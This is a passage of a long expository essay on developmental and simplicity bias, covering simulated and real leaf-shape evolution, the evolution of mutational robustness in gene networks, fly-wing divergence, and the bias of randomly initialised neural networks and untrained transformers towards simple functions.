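Unlike biomorphs, leaves have a natural history, so researchers can compare the frequencies in a model with what evolution produced. In *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes*, Malone, Martin and colleagues (2026) estimated how often leaves changed shape as flowering plants evolved, and compared this with how often random mutations change leaf shape in a computer model.

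They sorted leaves into four types. An unlobed leaf has a single blade without deep indentations, a lobed leaf has moderate indentations, a dissected leaf has deep ones, and a compound leaf is made up of separate leaflets. Geeta, Dávalos and colleagues had already found in *Keeping it simple* that simple leaves are the most common type today and were probably the ancestral one. In their sample of about 560 plants, 76 percent had unlobed leaves, and complex leaves became unlobed at a higher rate than the reverse.

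Malone and colleagues repeated the analysis with much more data. They classified by eye 8,911 images of dried plants from the Naturalis herbarium and placed the results on evolutionary trees. Adding the tree and data from the earlier study gave them five trees, two of species and three of genera.

Related species often have the same leaf shape because they inherited it, so a count of species does not show how often each shape evolved. Goodwin's figure for spiral leaves had this problem. Malone and colleagues instead assumed that a lineage switches between the four types at constant rates, one for each of the 12 possible changes, and estimated the rates that best accounted for the leaf shapes of the species in each evolutionary tree. In all five trees, changes to unlobed leaves had higher rates than changes away from them.

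The rate of change from complex to simple leaves can be higher than the reverse rate even when equal numbers of lineages change in each direction. Suppose complex leaves become simple at a rate of 4 percent per million years and simple leaves become complex at 1 percent. In the long run, 800 of every 1,000 lineages will have simple leaves and 200 will have complex ones, so eight will change in each direction every million years. If the first flowering plants had simple leaves, the share of lineages with simple leaves has fallen since then, despite the "trend" in the paper's title, and the rates explain why it did not fall further.

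### Growing 76,800 leaves

For the other half of the comparison, Malone and colleagues used a 2017 model by Adam Runions and colleagues. In this model, a leaf grows along its veins. Special points on its edge start new veins, which push the edge outwards, and tissue fills the space between the veins. A substance at the edge can block this filling and leave an indentation. As the gap between two points widens, a new point can form between them and start another vein.

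The model was not built to imitate any one species, so they first checked it against an experiment on thale cress, which normally has unlobed leaves. Switching on either of two genes, *STM* or *RCO*, gave the plant lobed leaves, but it formed separate leaflets only when both were on. In the model, longer growth stood in for *STM* and stronger blocking for *RCO*, and again only the two together produced leaflets. Of 25 combinations of the two settings, 20 gave unlobed leaves, four compound leaves and one a dissected leaf.

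They then let 100 of the model's 122 parameters mutate. They ran five random walks of 320 steps from each of 48 starting leaves, changing one parameter slightly at a time, which produced 76,800 leaves. They rejected physically implausible leaves, such as those with veins outside the blade, but otherwise applied no selection. A program classified the results.

| Leaf type | Starting leaves | First mutation scheme | Second mutation scheme |
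|---|---|---|---|
| Unlobed | 33.3% | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| Lobed | 16.7% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Dissected | 22.9% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Compound | 27.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The second scheme scaled each parameter's mutations to the range of values among the starting leaves. This rescaling changed the share of unlobed leaves by less than three percentage points, which partly answers the objection that the size of a region depends on how the axes are scaled. The chance that a walk was at an unlobed leaf eventually settled just below 80 percent, whatever type of leaf it started from.

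Malone and colleagues also measured how the regions are arranged, which gave a quantitative version of Alberch's map of regions and borders. When they linked each leaf to its six nearest neighbours of the same type, the unlobed leaves formed 146 separate groups, while each of the other types formed 255 to 315. Most of the complex leaves seemed to lie within the area that unlobed leaves occupied, at least in a two-dimensional projection of the parameters. If the same is true in the full parameter space, a complex leaf usually has an unlobed leaf nearby, but many unlobed leaves have no complex leaf nearby.

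The simulated shares of the four leaf types over time lay within the margins of error of those predicted from the trees, and the relative rates of change to and from unlobed leaves agreed well. The rates of change among lobed, dissected and compound leaves agreed much less well, and the trees also disagreed with one another on these rates. Selection may matter more for those changes, or the model may be less reliable for complex leaves. It is hard to tell which, because the data include so few complex leaves.

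### What the reviewers questioned

The journal *eLife*, which publishes reviews alongside papers, called the findings of *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes* "important" and the evidence "solid". One reviewer doubted that neutral evolution, meaning change without selection, had driven the trend. Malone and colleagues answered that they had shown only that mutation and development are enough to produce the bias; selection may also have contributed.

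The same reviewer asked whether neutral changes could happen fast enough. Malone and colleagues replied that a neutral mutation would take between thousands and tens of millions of years to spread through a plant species, while the evolutionary trees cover more than 150 million years. But this estimate omits the time it takes for a suitable mutation to arise. The main comparison cannot answer the question either, because a step in the simulation has no fixed length in years. Malone and colleagues therefore divided each set of rates by its average and tested only the ratios between rates.

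The other reviewer objected that any random walk through 100 dimensions tends to end up in the largest region, a tendency that has nothing to do with leaves. Malone and colleagues agreed that the relative sizes of the regions cause the bias, and said this was their point. That is a fair reply, but it makes the result depend heavily on one model. The simulation applies to real plants only if unlobed leaves make up roughly the same share of the forms plant development can produce as they do of the model's parameter space. Repeating the study with a different model of leaf growth would be a good test.

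Real mutations may also change several parameters at once. Malone and colleagues expect the bias to persist as long as mutations move through the parameter space about equally in all directions. Real mutations may not, because they disable genes more often than they create new functions. If complex leaves generally depend on extra gene activity, as they did in thale cress, the true bias could be stronger than in the model.

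Classification errors are a smaller worry. In a sample of 200 simulated leaves, the program and a human agreed on the type of leaf 78.5 percent of the time, but most of the disagreements involved lobed leaves. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a leaf was unlobed.

Malone and colleagues found support for an idea more basic than the bound on P(x), that a form which needs fewer precise settings will arise more often. They did not test the bound itself, which applies to maps with many outputs. Their study had only four leaf types, which people had ranked as simple or complex by eye. They suggest that later work could measure the complexity of each leaf's outline with a compression algorithm.

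The hardest thing to explain may be how well the rates agree. In a plant species with an effective population of 10,000, an average advantage of less than 0.002 percent for either kind of leaf would double or halve the ratio between the rates, according to the formula for long-run evolution adapted to organisms with two sets of genes. Leaf shape can affect a plant's temperature, water supply, light and losses to insects, so it is hard to believe that selection is always that weak. Selection may favour lobes in some habitats and smooth edges in others, so that its effects nearly cancel out across thousands of lineages. This would fit the evidence that leaf size often predicts a plant's ecology better than leaf shape does. Alternatively, selection may have favoured one kind of leaf overall, and the model's errors may happen to make up for leaving it out.

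## Whether the bias is free or was itself selected, 1996 to 2026

Malone and colleagues took the rules of leaf growth as given and simulated which shapes mutation produces under them. But those rules evolved too, so a bias towards some shapes may exist because selection favoured ancestors that produced them more readily. This is the best reply adaptationists have to structuralism, and finding a bias cannot refute it because both sides can expect one.

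### Selection for a stable outcome

In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington used the word canalization for an organism's ability to develop in the same way despite disturbances. Selection can easily explain why organisms withstand common disturbances such as heat or hunger. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* notes that their ability to withstand mutations is harder to explain. Mutations are rare, so protection against them is seldom useful.

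Andreas Wagner introduced a model of this problem in 1996. Each gene in a small network is either on (+1) or off (−1), and each has a positive or negative effect, called a weight, on every gene. To update a gene, we multiply each gene's state by its weight on the gene being updated and add up the results. The gene turns on if the sum is positive and off if it is negative. The weights are the genotype, and the stable pattern that the network reaches from a fixed starting state is the phenotype. Individuals whose networks reach the wrong pattern, or never settle, die. The others reproduce, and mutation changes some of their offspring's weights.

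In *Wagner's Canalization Model*, Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett (2006) analyse a two-gene version of the model. Suppose gene 1 starts on, gene 2 starts off, and selection requires both to end up on. For either gene, let x be the weight of its input from gene 1 and y the weight of its input from gene 2. At the first step each gene receives x − y, and once both are on, each receives x + y. Both sums must be positive, so x must be greater than the absolute value of y. If the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, a quarter of genes meet this condition, and both genes meet it in one network in 16.

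Suppose a mutation replaces one of a gene's two weights with a new random number. If y is 0.1, the gene still works after 67.5 percent of such mutations when x is 0.9, but after only 32.5 percent when x is 0.2. Both genes behave identically in the parents, so neither parent has a direct selective advantage. But the parent with the more fragile gene loses more of its offspring, and its descendants become rarer. Among random networks that work, a gene still works after half of these mutations on average. In a very large population under this selection, the figure rises to about 54 percent.

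One network in 16 still works, but the population has moved to a region of the map where mutation does less damage. A count of all possible networks therefore cannot detect evolved canalization.

Wagner (1997) reports in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?* that long periods of selection for a stable pattern substantially reduced the fraction of mutations that changed it. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett found that robustness also evolved when selection favored any stable pattern rather than a particular one. Selection for stability could have produced the canalizing rules that are so common in models of real gene networks.

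However, selection for robustness to mutation is weak. The more robust parent gains only because fewer of its mutant offspring fail, so its advantage cannot exceed the mutation rate. If one offspring in 10,000 has a mutation in these weights, the difference between 67.5 and 32.5 percent raises fitness by only 0.0035 percent. In a population of 10,000, drift overwhelms an advantage that small. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett point out that if population size times mutation rate is small, the population visits all working networks equally often. Their simulations of four genes used 10,000 individuals and an average of about one mutation per offspring, which strongly favours the effect. Frequency-bias arguments are strongest in the opposite conditions, when mutations are so rare that a population has to wait for them.

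Sexual reproduction may help make robustness advantageous. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness in a Model* simulated the segment polarity network, which helps pattern the segments of insect embryos. Robustness evolved furthest in sexual populations with two sets of genes, even when the mutation rate was only one divided by the population size. Sex reshuffles the versions of genes in every generation, so a successful version of one gene has to work with many different versions of the others.

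### Learning from past environments

In Wagner's model the favoured pattern never changes. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, studied what happens when it does. Richard Watson, a co-author, and others had already shown that an evolving gene network can store the correlations among traits that selection has favoured, much as a neural network stores patterns from its training data. Kouvaris and colleagues asked whether evolution could also learn to produce useful forms that selection had never favoured. They expected the conditions that help or hinder learning to have the same effect on evolution.

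| Learning | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Past environments |
| New test examples | Environments the population has not met |
| Connections in a neural network | Regulatory connections between genes |
| Size of each learning step | Speed at which the environment changes |
| Overfitting, or memorising the examples at the expense of new cases | Development that produces little except past forms |
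| Noise in the training data | Random variation in what selection favours |
| A penalty for large or numerous connections | A fitness cost of strong or numerous connections |

Their simulated animals had four body parts, each with two useful versions, such as front wings present or absent. This gave 2^4 = 16 useful animals. Selection favoured only three of them, one at a time, switching at regular intervals. Mutations could change the starting state of the embryo and, much more slowly, the network that turned it into an adult. Afterwards, the researchers gave the evolved network 5,000 random embryos and counted the adults it produced.

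When the environment changed about every two generations, the network produced a single compromise that matched none of the three past targets. When it changed about every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed about every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and three new combinations of their parts. But the network overfitted, producing the new combinations much less often than the targets, and it did not produce all 16 animals at any rate of change. In a similar run, the network at first became better at producing the whole family, then kept improving on the three past targets while becoming worse at the rest.

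Random variation in the targets and a penalty on strong connections each made the new combinations more common. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best. The network then produced all 16 animals as often as it should and adapted faster to new targets. But if the penalty was too high, the network learned nothing.

A penalty on connections helps because three environments are a small sample. Any two body parts must either match in at least two of the three or differ in at least two, so they always seem linked to some degree. The traits within one part, by contrast, go together in all three. The penalty can favour keeping connections that reflect a reliable link and losing those that reflect an accidental one. But if two parts had happened to match in all three environments, the penalty could not have revealed that they were independent.

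This requires no foresight, because selection acts only on present fitness. The evolved bias is useful later because the new environments in the simulation recombine the same parts. If a new environment favoured a version of a part that had never been useful before, the bias would probably hinder adaptation.

Before selection, the network produced all patterns equally often, so selection created the entire bias. A biologist who saw only the final network would find that random embryos develop into well-formed animals, and might easily conclude, wrongly, that this was order for free. The model shows that such a mistake is possible, but not how often selection produced the biases in real organisms. Real development has physical and chemical biases from the start, and the researchers chose the levels of noise and cost that worked best.

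### Forty million years of fly wings

Fly wings suit this question because researchers have measured how mutations change them. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (2017), Houle, Bolstad and colleagues located 12 points where veins meet on over 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. They converted these positions into wing size and 20 measures of shape. They compared the variation that new mutations caused in inbred *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genetic variation within one population, and the differences among more than 100 species.

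All three had nearly the same pattern. On logarithmic scales, mutational variance explained 92 percent of the variation in how much species had diverged across directions of shape change. Divergence was also almost exactly proportional to mutational variance, so a direction with twice the mutational variance had about twice the divergence.

The match is about as close as a structuralist could want, but wings evolved far too slowly for drift alone to explain it. If wing shape did not affect fitness, species would diverge by drift, in proportion to mutation and at a predictable rate. The actual rate was less than one ten-thousandth of that. At ten generations a year, mutation creates as much variance in about 19 years (187 generations) as evolution did in a million years. A lack of variation does not explain the slow rate either, because breeders can change wing shape more in tens of generations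 than evolution typically did in a million years.

Houle and colleagues found no standard model that fitted all their results on wings. In most models where selection keeps wings close to a slowly moving optimum, divergence depends on how the optimum moves and hardly at all on mutation. The close resemblance between related species rules out other models.

In mutation experiments, some parts of the genome mutate more than others, which could affect the pattern of variation. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, avoided this problem by comparing the left and right wings of individual flies. Both wings have the same genes and grew in the same environment, so random differences between them come from accidents of development. They measured these differences in 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a black scavenger fly.

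The directions in which left and right wings differed most were also those in which 36 kinds of sepsid fly had diverged most (r² = 0.77). They matched the effects of mutation in *Drosophila melanogaster* almost as well (r² = 0.76), although the two families separated about 64 million years ago. The match with divergence among *Drosophila* and its relatives was weaker (r² = 0.38). Development therefore seems to have responded to accidents and mutations in similar ways for a very long time.

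Change on a shorter timescale was less predictable. Differences between northern and southern populations of *Sepsis punctum* matched the developmental pattern only moderately, and the effects of temperature on wing shape did not match it significantly. Both kinds of change mostly involve the relative width of the wing, which can evidently change without following that pattern.

*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025), by the same two researchers, extended the comparison to 933 species and about 185 million years, using published photographs and drawings of wings. Divergence among fly families still correlated strongly with mutation (r = 0.89) and with left-right differences (r = 0.87). It was still about 10,000 times slower than drift would predict, even assuming only one generation a year.

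### Explaining slow but predictable change

Mutation could still be steering wing evolution if most mutations had harmful side effects elsewhere in the body, because selection would remove them and leave only a few for evolution to use. But for divergence to stay proportional to mutation, the harmful share would have to be about the same in every direction of shape change, which Houle and colleagues considered implausible. Rohner and Berger looked for such side effects in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum* and found no relationship between wing shape and survival, speed of development or other components of fitness, although they could have missed subtle effects. They also found that wing shape had not evolved faster on branches of the evolutionary tree where it followed the most variable directions. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of variation limited evolution in the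 other directions.

Another possibility is that the best wing shape fluctuates quickly within fixed limits. Populations can follow these changes more closely in directions with more genetic variation, so species differ most in those directions, while long-term change remains slow. Agnes Holstad and colleagues proposed this to explain similar patterns over a few million years. The explanation is less convincing for flies, because fly families have remained distinct for tens of millions of years, and such fluctuation alone would not preserve their differences.

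Rohner and Berger prefer the explanation that selection on combinations of traits shaped both development and divergence. For example, larger wings may need different proportions to work well. If selection favoured the same combinations of size and shape for long enough, development might have evolved to produce them readily. Wing shape changes with size in similar ways within and between species. But when Rohner and Berger removed the effect of size from the differences between species, most of the match with mutation remained, so selection for proportions that suit wing size cannot be the whole explanation.

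Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a simpler explanation. Suppose a mutation moves a vein and also enlarges the wing. If selection opposes larger wings, it will remove the mutation even though the vein's position doesn't affect fitness. Selection on size alone can therefore slow the evolution of many features of shape.

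Cai simulated this with the measured pattern of mutations and found that divergence in shape still followed mutation but was about 100 times slower than under drift. That leaves another factor of at least 100 to explain. Stronger selection on size might explain it, but nobody knows whether selection in nature is that strong.

Some evidence suggests that selection does act on size. Relative to the amount that mutation adds, wing size has only about a fifth as much genetic variation in the population as a typical measure of shape, as we would expect if selection keeps removing it. Cai also compared how evenly genetic and mutational variation are spread across combinations of traits. Genetic variation should be about as uneven as mutational variation if selection favoured the same combinations that mutation produces, but more even if selection acted mainly on size. In real flies it is more even,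 and by a wider margin than in Cai's simulations, so selection on size is probably not the only cause.

Cai's model takes the pattern of mutations as given, so it can explain why species diverged in the directions that mutation favours, but not why mutation favours those directions. The wing data show that a bias in mutation can predict the direction of evolution extremely well even when selection controls the speed of evolution, but they do not yet show that selection created the bias.

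### Telling inherent bias from evolved bias

One test is to compare evolved gene networks with random ones. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, asked whether a circuit's high robustness is remarkable or typical of circuits with similar wiring. If random networks with the same numbers of genes and connections are just as robust, we need not suppose that selection increased robustness, but if the evolved networks are much more robust, their wiring statistics alone cannot explain the difference.

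The result depends on which random networks we use for comparison. In the two-gene example, only one random network in 16 works, so a comparison with all random networks would mix the effects of selecting for networks that work and selecting for robust ones. Comparing evolved networks only with random networks that work isolates the rise from 50 to 54 percent. Even requiring stability excludes most random networks. *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling* (Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman, 2012) found that random networks fall into repeating cycles more often than they settle into a fixed pattern. But matching random networks to evolved ones on too many features can hide the effect of selection. If selection made the rules of real genes canalizing, random networks with equally canalizing rules would already include much of what selection achieved.

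Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, compared evolved and randomly generated networks that convert a signal into the production of a protein. Networks with the same fitness can respond differently, for example as a reversible or an irreversible switch. If one response is more common among evolved networks than among equally fit random ones, the number of networks that produce it cannot explain the difference, but selection for mutational robustness could.

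*Variation in mutational (co)variances* points out how surprising it is that mutations in effectively a single genetic background predict evolution over tens of millions of years. Biologists can measure mutations in real organisms, and measurements in distant species could show whether the pattern has stayed the same. If it has, either development is hard to change or selection has continued to favour the same pattern. Comparing species that have experienced different selection would help to tell these explanations apart.

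Even among strains from one population, the effect of mutation on size can depend on the starting genotype. *Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?* describes an experiment in which King and McGuigan let mutations build up for 32 generations in strains of *Drosophila serrata*. In three of the four strains they analysed, mutations tended to make wings smaller, and this tendency was stronger in the two strains with the largest wings than in the one with the smallest. The experiment does not show whether the pattern of effects on wing shape varies as much between strains.

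The most direct test would be to change selection and see whether the bias changes too. In the gene networks simulated by Draghi and Whitlock (2012), genetic correlations between traits changed rapidly when selection changed. Researchers could breed flies for an unusual combination of wing traits over many generations, then measure the differences between their left and right wings. This would not require waiting for new mutations to build up, and Rohner and Berger needed fewer than 100 flies of each species for such measurements. If the directions of these differences shifted towards the new combination in several independent lines but not in unselected ones, selection would have changed the bias. If they did not, the bias might be inherent in how wings form, or it might take longer to evolve.

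## Randomly initialised neural networks: order, chaos and simple functions, 2016 to 2026

Researchers can draw new random weights for an artificial neural network as often as they like, change its design, and count the results, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of fly wings to see which biases selection created.

Such a network consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Two common curves are tanh, which is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Before training, engineers set the weights to random numbers, a step called initialisation.

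### The slope again

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) calculated what happens to two similar inputs as they pass through a network with random weights. Their calculation closely resembles the one Derrida and Pomeau made for Boolean networks.

Suppose each layer has N nodes, and each weight is a random number with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N. Two similar inputs lead to slightly different sums at each node. The activation function φ multiplies each small difference by its slope at that point, φ′. The next layer then adds up N of these differences with random weights. Since the weights are independent, the squares of the contributions add up on average, so the mean squared difference between the two signals changes in each layer by the factor

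χ₁ = σ_w² × (average of φ′²).

If χ₁ is below 1, similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and the network is ordered. If it is above 1, they move apart, and the network is chaotic.

| | Random Boolean network | Random neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two copies | Share of nodes in different states | Mean squared difference between the nodes' sums |
| Factor per step or layer | K × 2p(1 − p) | σ_w² × average squared slope |
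| First part of the factor | Number of inputs per node | Total variance of a node's incoming weights |
| Second part of the factor | Chance that a changed input changes the output | How strongly the output responds to a changed sum |

The slope of tanh is 1 where the sum is zero and approaches 0 where the curve levels off. With σ_w² = 1.95 and an offset variance of 0.09, the average squared slope is about 0.51, so χ₁ is 1 and the network lies on the boundary. Larger weights push more nodes onto the flat parts of the curve. This lowers the average squared slope, but not enough to make up for the larger weights, so the network becomes chaotic.

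An ordinary neural network has new weights in every layer, just as Derrida and Pomeau's annealed model has new rules at every step. In *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) also analysed networks that use the same random weights in every layer, which correspond to Kauffman's fixed networks. They found that very wide networks of both kinds compute the same functions with the same probabilities. The same was true of circuits made of Boolean gates.

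### How far a signal travels

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that χ₁ limits how deep a network can be and still learn. In the ordered regime, the squared difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/|ln χ₁| layers. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about 6/|ln χ₁| layers, though they did not know why the factor was six. This limit is about 57 layers if χ₁ is 0.9 and nearly 600 if it is 0.99.

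To adjust the weights, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The gradient's squared size also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer as the calculation moves back from the output. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the squared gradient to about one part in 38,000, so the early layers hardly learn. A factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000, so their weights change wildly.

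Very deep networks of this plain kind therefore have to start near the edge of chaos. Kauffman had suggested that evolution moves gene networks there, whereas engineers put neural networks there on purpose or add components that keep signals stable in other ways. But *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that some tanh networks on the boundary still train poorly because too many of their nodes are on the flat parts of the curve.

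The formula for χ₁ is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Caesar (2026) explains in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that in narrower layers the factor varies at random from layer to layer. If each layer is equally likely to multiply a squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9, the average over many networks stays the same. But a typical network has about as many 1.1s as 0.9s, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so the difference slowly shrinks. A few networks with unusually many 1.1s keep the average up, much as a few extraordinary networks account for the average number of attractors in Kauffman's model.

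This matters in practice because engineers usually train one network, not the average of many. When tanh networks with 64 nodes per layer started on the theoretical boundary, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8 percent of its value at the output. Raising the weight variance by about 0.14 puts such networks on their true boundary, where the figure was 83 percent.

### Where the parallel ends

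In these calculations, each layer corresponds to a time step. But a signal passes through each layer of an ordinary neural network only once, so there are no attractors to compare with cell types. Chaos lasts only until the final layer, which is why Poole and colleagues call it transient.

Order is also less desirable in neural networks than in Kauffman's theory, where it kept cells stable. A very deep ordered network gives nearly the same output for every input, so it is useless for telling pictures apart.

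Mozeika and colleagues calculated that, at unlimited depth, random ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs compute only constant functions, which give the same answer to every input. If each node instead outputs only the sign of its sum, every possible function is equally likely, as long as the network also receives a constant input. Random Boolean circuits have the same two extremes. Circuits of OR gates all end up computing one function, while circuits of majority gates, given suitable inputs, compute all functions equally often. OR is one of Kauffman's canalizing rules, but majority is not, because no single input can determine the majority among three or more.

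Neither extreme usefully favours simple functions, since one produces very few different functions and the other favours no function over any other. Hamzi and Dingle found something similar when they added noise to a short equation from chaos theory. With too little noise, the sequences it produced were nearly all the same, and with too much they were nearly random. Sequences became gradually less common as their complexity increased only when the noise was at intermediate levels.

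### Counting functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how often random weights produce each function. They used a network small enough for some functions to turn up repeatedly, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU nodes, and one binary output.

Seven such inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so we can write it as a string of 128 bits. There are therefore 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If random weights produced all functions equally often, we would not expect to see the same one twice.

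In samples of up to 10 billion random networks, some functions appeared again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency and found that the function ranked r had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1.1 percent, and the thousandth about 0.001 percent. The common functions were all simple by the compression measure that Dingle and colleagues had used for RNA, and the highest probability found at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

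If the ranking law holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude. But a sample of 10 billion can cover only the first eight or so, and the rest is extrapolated. The evidence for larger networks is also less direct. For a network that classifies images, Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at how it labelled 1,000 photographs, and estimated the probabilities instead of counting. More probable labellings were again simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

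As with organisms, a bias towards any one simple form over any one complex form does not make most random networks simple. Under the ranking law, the 10^19 most common functions together have only half of the total probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions with that complexity. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

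This is still very different from no bias. Suppose complexity runs from 1 to 128 bits and the two effects cancel exactly. A random network then has about a 16 percent chance of computing a function of 20 bits or fewer. If we instead picked one of the 2^128 functions at random, the chance would be about 3 in 10^33.

### A proof for one node

A map that produced all functions equally often would satisfy the bound on P(x), so the bound does not prove that a network has any bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof, short enough to follow by hand, that the simplest neural network is biased.

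A perceptron is a network with a single node. The version studied has no offset, so it adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Suppose it has two inputs, with weights of size 3 and 1, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative.

| Weights | Inputs that give 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 3 and −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
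| −3 and 1 | 01 | 1 |
| −3 and −1 | none | 0 |

Each choice of signs gives a different number of 1s, so all four numbers are equally likely. The same is true for any number of inputs n. The number of 1s equals the number of groups of weights whose sizes add up to more than those of the negative weights. In the second row, the negative weight has size 1, and two groups have a larger total: the 3 alone, and the 3 and 1 together. There are 2^n groups, and each is the set of negative weights for one choice of signs. Unless two groups have the same total, each choice gives a different number of 1s, so every number from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^(−n), whatever the sizes of the weights.

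A random perceptron with seven inputs outputs 0 for all 128 input combinations with probability 1/128. It outputs 1 for exactly one combination with the same probability, and only seven of the functions it can compute do this, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions output 1 for 64 combinations, and their total probability is also 1/128. Individual functions that give nearly all combinations the same output are therefore much more probable on average. These are the "low-entropy" functions of the title. A function picked at random from all 2^128 would nearly always output 1 for between about 50 and 80 combinations.

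A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of all functions, so it is very different from a modern network. But Mingard and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low-entropy functions. This agrees with the result that extremely deep ReLU networks compute only constants.

Low entropy is not the same as simplicity. A function that copies its first input is very simple, but it outputs as many 0s as 1s, so its entropy is as high as possible. In the simulations, simple functions were often more probable even among those with the same number of 1s, but the proof does not cover this. Unlike the preference for low entropy, this preference depended on the distribution of the weights.

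### Larger weights and other curves

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the bias towards simple functions survives a change in design, as it should if it comes from how neural networks work in general. They used tanh networks with seven inputs and ten layers, and raised the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8, which took the networks far into the chaotic regime.

At σ_w = 1, the probabilities resembled those of the ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias was much weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Because the average probability is only about 3 × 10^−39, even the simplest functions had a probability of roughly 3 in 100 trillion. As complexity increased, the probability of a function no longer fell fast enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

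A small shortfall changes the result completely. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but divides the probability of each function by only 1.5, each level of complexity is a third more likely than the one below it, and a level 50 bits higher is nearly 2 million times as likely. Such a random network will almost always compute a complex function. After training, the networks that started at σ_w = 8 also did much worse on new examples when the correct function was simple.

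ReLU networks hardly changed when Mingard and colleagues increased the weights. Doubling a node's sum doubles its ReLU output, so larger weights and offsets mostly rescale the signal without changing which inputs end up above zero. In a tanh network, doubling the sums pushes the nodes towards the flat parts of the curve, where they act more like switches.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of designs. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs and plotted each network's output over a grid as a greyscale image. They treated functions as more complex when their images were finely speckled rather than smooth. ReLU networks produced smooth images at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the images became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

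Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler at any depth, because much of the signal then bypasses the curves. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together made the functions more complex. The number of nodes per layer had no effect.

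Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards smooth functions. It adds up waves of all frequencies, and its weights set the height of each, so random weights produce a picture like television static. Standard training works on it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

These networks can represent many of the same functions, but the same function can occupy different shares of their parameter spaces. Similarly, if we pick points on a disc by drawing the angle and the distance from the centre uniformly at random, half of them fall within half the radius of the centre, a region with only a quarter of the area. Drawing points evenly by area would put a quarter there. As in Raup's cube, the shares depend on how the parameters describe the outcomes.

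Network designs also differ in which functions are simple for them. Parity is whether an odd number of inputs are on. It is easy to describe, but changing any one input changes the answer, and it is hard for standard networks to learn. Average sensitivity measures simplicity by how much the output changes on average when one input changes. By this measure, parity is as complex as a function can be. For a Boolean rule, the chance that changing an input changes the output, added up over all inputs, is the same quantity that determines whether a Boolean network is critical.

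In a task of adding numbers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks could fit the training examples for the more rapidly varying versions but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded once Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of their signals. Others failed even with tuning. Matching the overall level of complexity is therefore not enough, because two designs can prefer equally complex functions but different kinds of pattern.

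### Untrained transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have some components that favour complexity and others that favour simplicity. Attention, which lets each word draw on the others, favours complexity because it multiplies signals together, while residual connections and normalisation favour simplicity. *Neural Redshift* tested the balance by giving GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random weights and using it to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made them more repetitive, and replacing it with tanh or a sine wave made them less repetitive, much as in the small networks.

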